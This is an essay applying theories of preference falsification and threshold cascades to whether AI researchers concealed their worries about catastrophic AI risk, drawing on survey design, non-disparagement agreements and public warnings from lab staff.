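In *Chameleon voters and public choice*, Kuran (1987) modelled a society where people vote openly and pressure groups compete for their support. Each person has a private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot. They choose which policy to advocate by considering that preference, social pressure and the value they place on integrity. A policy that few people privately want can then win strong public support.

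Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* develops the idea of preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the book's definition of a "public preference" as the preference a person ends up conveying to others. Kuran uses "public opinion" only for the distribution of these public preferences, and calls the distribution of private preferences "private opinion". An anonymous poll is meant to measure private opinion, while conference talks and social media posts reveal public opinion.

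Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, describe three benefits that the theory of preference falsification attributes to taking a public position: the outcome itself, the reputation that comes from taking a side, and the satisfaction of speaking truthfully. In a large group, one person's statement hardly affects the outcome, so the outcome doesn't influence what she decides to say. A researcher who wants her field to slow down would gain as much from a slowdown if she had kept quiet, so she weighs only her reputation against the satisfaction of speaking truthfully.

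Some invented numbers show how this produces a tipping point. Suppose that keeping quiet earns her 10 points of reputation multiplied by the share of colleagues who keep quiet, and speaking earns her 10 points multiplied by the share who speak. Keeping quiet also costs her 4 points in discomfort at misrepresenting herself. If S is the share who speak, she joins them once

10S ≥ 10(1 − S) − 4,

which happens when S reaches 0.3. A colleague who finds insincerity twice as uncomfortable would speak when S reached 0.1. Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) builds its model in the same way. Each side can reward its supporters more as it grows, and people with the strongest private views pay most for hiding them.

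The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already called such tipping points "thresholds" in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will.

### A cascade among ten researchers

Suppose ten researchers all privately think an AI catastrophe is plausible, but each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have. These thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one researcher at each. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with a threshold of 1. Those two prompt the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

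If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the group's thresholds would be 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The researcher with a threshold of 0 would still speak, but the cascade would stop there because everyone else needs to hear at least two people first. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten people would still hold the same private view. But an outsider would hear worry from all ten people in the original group and from only one, apparently an eccentric, in the altered group.

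Granovetter used a version with 100 people. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for a complete cascade. For every number of speakers k smaller than the whole group, including zero, more than k people must have thresholds of k or less. The altered group stops at one speaker because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. If everyone has a threshold of 1, nobody speaks, even though each person would speak after just one other person had.

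These stalls depend on people following their thresholds exactly. When Macy and Evtushenko simulated people who occasionally acted too early or too late, the unpredictability caused by small differences in thresholds largely vanished. One researcher who speaks a little before she feels safe can restart a stalled cascade, so a silence that depends on a single cautious person is unlikely to last.

Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran's rule ended, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran explained the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in the same way. He argued that people who hid their dislike of the regimes had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances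 of an uprising.

Ross and Wang treat a tendency to reverse suddenly as the characteristic sign of a norm that rests on preference falsification. The public warnings about AI in the spring of 2023, about a year after the metasurvey, may have been such a reversal, or researchers may have changed their minds after seeing what ChatGPT and GPT-4, both released in the meantime, could do.

### Hiding a belief about risk

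The catastrophe statement was about what is plausible, so agreeing with it expressed a belief rather than a preference. "Preference falsification" therefore fits less well than Kuran's related term "knowledge falsification," which means misrepresenting what one knows or believes under perceived social pressure.

Preference falsification and knowledge falsification often go together, because hiding a preference convincingly means hiding the reasons for it. A researcher who privately wants limits on large models might falsify her preference by saying publicly that she supports building them. To make her support credible, she might also falsify her knowledge by telling colleagues that talk of catastrophe is science fiction, although she believes otherwise.

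Kuran also distinguishes falsification, in which people express a view they don't hold, from self-censorship, in which they only withhold their real view. Someone who never mentions catastrophe at conferences may be censoring herself, but she may also have no opinion on the subject, so her silence alone is poor evidence that she is hiding one.

Ross and Wang explain that people who keep expressing a false preference sometimes come to hold it, which relieves the strain of insincerity. If worried researchers had talked themselves out of their worry in this way before 2022, an anonymous survey would have found no hidden worry.

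### Hiding is different from being misjudged

Whether people hide their views and whether colleagues guess those views correctly are separate matters, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Colleagues guess correctly | Colleagues guess wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **People speak honestly** | Researchers argue openly, and everyone knows the field is divided | A loud minority passes for the majority |
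| **People hide their views** | An open secret: everyone knows what nobody will say | Each person objects privately and feels alone |

In Kuran's example of Eastern Europe before 1989, people hid their own views and misjudged what others thought. The metasurvey's result on scaling can be explained without any hiding. Michael and colleagues mention social media and a small number of dominant voices as general reasons why researchers might misjudge opinion in their own field. Those who doubted that scale would solve everything could have said so freely and still reached fewer people than the enthusiasts did.

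Ross and Wang find a similar difference in the classic research on student drinking. A student who overestimates how much others drink may never have formed an opinion about how much students ought to drink, so she may have no preference to hide. People who falsify their preferences, by contrast, knowingly tell different audiences contradictory things.

Michael and colleagues suggest that views went unvoiced in only one group, critics of the field's scientific standards. Even their silence would be self-censorship rather than preference falsification, unless they also praised work they thought was poor.

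People can also sincerely want something and not do it because they don't know how to do it well. Most respondents wanted more interdisciplinary work, and Michael and colleagues ask why researchers weren't already doing it. They suggest that few people know how to get useful results from it.

### What a test would need

The most direct test would be to match people's anonymous answers about catastrophe with their public papers, talks and posts, then count how many contradicted themselves. The metasurvey collected one private answer to each statement and included no such comparison. Respondents could choose to identify themselves at the end, so a partial match might have been possible, but people willing to attach their names to their answers are probably the least likely to be hiding anything.

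A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view they would not admit to even in an anonymous survey. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees, for example, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus the sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, the difference of 0.4 implies that about 40% agree with the sensitive statement. Only people who agree with all five statements or none of them reveal their answer to the sensitive one. If only 30% agree when asked directly, about 10% of respondents would seem to be hiding their agreement.

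This privacy makes the estimate less precise, a trade-off that *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) examines. By a rough calculation, if the number of harmless statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, a list experiment on catastrophe with the metasurvey's 327 respondents would have had a margin of error of about 23 points, compared with about 5 for the direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would have taken about 6,300 respondents, roughly everyone eligible for the survey.

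Michael and colleagues relied on anonymity instead. They promised not to release individual responses and let people answer "prefer not to say". These conditions are close to the secret ballot that Kuran uses to define a private preference. Ross and Wang, however, argue that people who falsify their preferences will usually give an investigator the false version too, unless they think the investigator shares their minority view. The metasurvey's investigators were other NLP researchers, and respondents could not know how sympathetic those researchers were to their views.

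The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey also advises against treating its answers as purely private beliefs, describing them as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". Respondents might answer according to where they think they stand relative to the field's received wisdom, rather than the exact wording of a statement. Someone who found colleagues complacent might agree that catastrophe is plausible to push back against them, while someone tired of the subject might disagree to push back against the concern. Signalling could therefore have raised the 36% agreement rate as easily as lowered it.

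If many worried researchers had kept quiet, colleagues who judged by what they heard should have underestimated how common the worry was. The average prediction of 37% is evidence against this, but it does not rule out that researchers hid their views. Worried researchers might have avoided the subject in public but confided in friends, so their colleagues could still have guessed accurately.

Respondents predicted what share of people would *answer* "agree" or "weakly agree", rather than what share privately believed the statement. Suppose that 50% of researchers thought a catastrophe plausible, but 14% of the whole group would not admit it even anonymously. The survey would have recorded 36%, and a colleague who knew about the reluctance would have predicted 36%. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but comparing predictions with answers could not have detected it.

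### Pressure on people who were worried

Evidence from outside the survey comes mostly from later years and from AI companies. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center wrote in the introduction that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

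That aim closely matches a mechanism in Kuran's model, in which people who learn that concealment is widespread expect more of their peers to speak out. If enough of them are near their own thresholds for speaking, a cascade begins. The introduction shows that the organizers believed researchers felt pressure. The signatures are weaker evidence that anyone had been hiding their views, since several prominent signatories had spoken out long before. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

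Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced earlier the same month that he had left Google. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, though he added that the company had acted very responsibly. So a famous scientist near retirement felt that his job limited what he could comfortably say. But Hinton also told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and no longer did. His warnings came at least partly from a recent change of mind, so they are poor evidence that he was hiding the same worry in 2022.

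Contracts are stronger evidence of pressure. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed were barred from revealing that the terms existed. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. The company released most former employees from the terms. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he thought refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth.

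Because of such terms, outsiders could not take a former employee's silence about OpenAI as approval. But the terms covered only criticism of one company, so someone bound by them could still say that AI might cause a catastrophe. They led to silence rather than false statements, so their effect was closer to self-censorship than to knowledge falsification.

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, comes closer to showing concealment. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept people like them from raising concerns. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to set up anonymous ways of reporting risks. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. These six evidently held views they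 would not express under their own names. A current Google DeepMind employee, however, did sign by name.

By 2025 some people at AI laboratories were openly expressing alarm. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced his departure that January and said the pace of AI development terrified him. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a public resignation letter that the world was in peril from AI and other crises, and that it was hard to let values govern actions at work. Adler and Sharma spoke as they left or afterwards, which is consistent with pressure on employees to stay quiet. But it is hard to argue that belief in catastrophic risk was itself taboo at Anthropic, given Amodei's public estimate.

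Little of this applies directly to the metasurvey's respondents. Nearly three quarters were academics, who answered before any of these events and were unlikely to be bound by a company's exit agreement. If they felt pressure to hide worry about AI, it probably came from reviewers, hiring committees and the prospect of ridicule.

### Rewards for sounding alarmed

Kuran's theory also implies that people may express more worry than they feel if alarm brings money or attention. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, argued in *Wired* in November 2022 that wealthy donors linked to effective altruism were steering research and young researchers towards speculative dangers. Such funding gives people a reason to emphasize catastrophe, but it could also attract people who were already worried and give them larger platforms. In that case, public statements would sound more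 alarmed than the field was, even though everyone in the debate was sincere.

In 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main deep learning team, said that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to win regulation that would burden open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of rival laboratories of similar lobbying. Both had interests of their own, since Ng invests in AI start-ups and Meta was releasing its models openly.

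Altman's 2015 warning fits this explanation poorly because it predates OpenAI and any products that regulation could have protected. A company can also lobby for rules that suit it while its leaders sincerely believe what they say about the danger. Showing that they exaggerated would require the same kind of evidence as showing hidden worry, such as a calm private message from someone who was warning of danger in public. Gebru, Ng and LeCun pointed to incentives but produced no such message.
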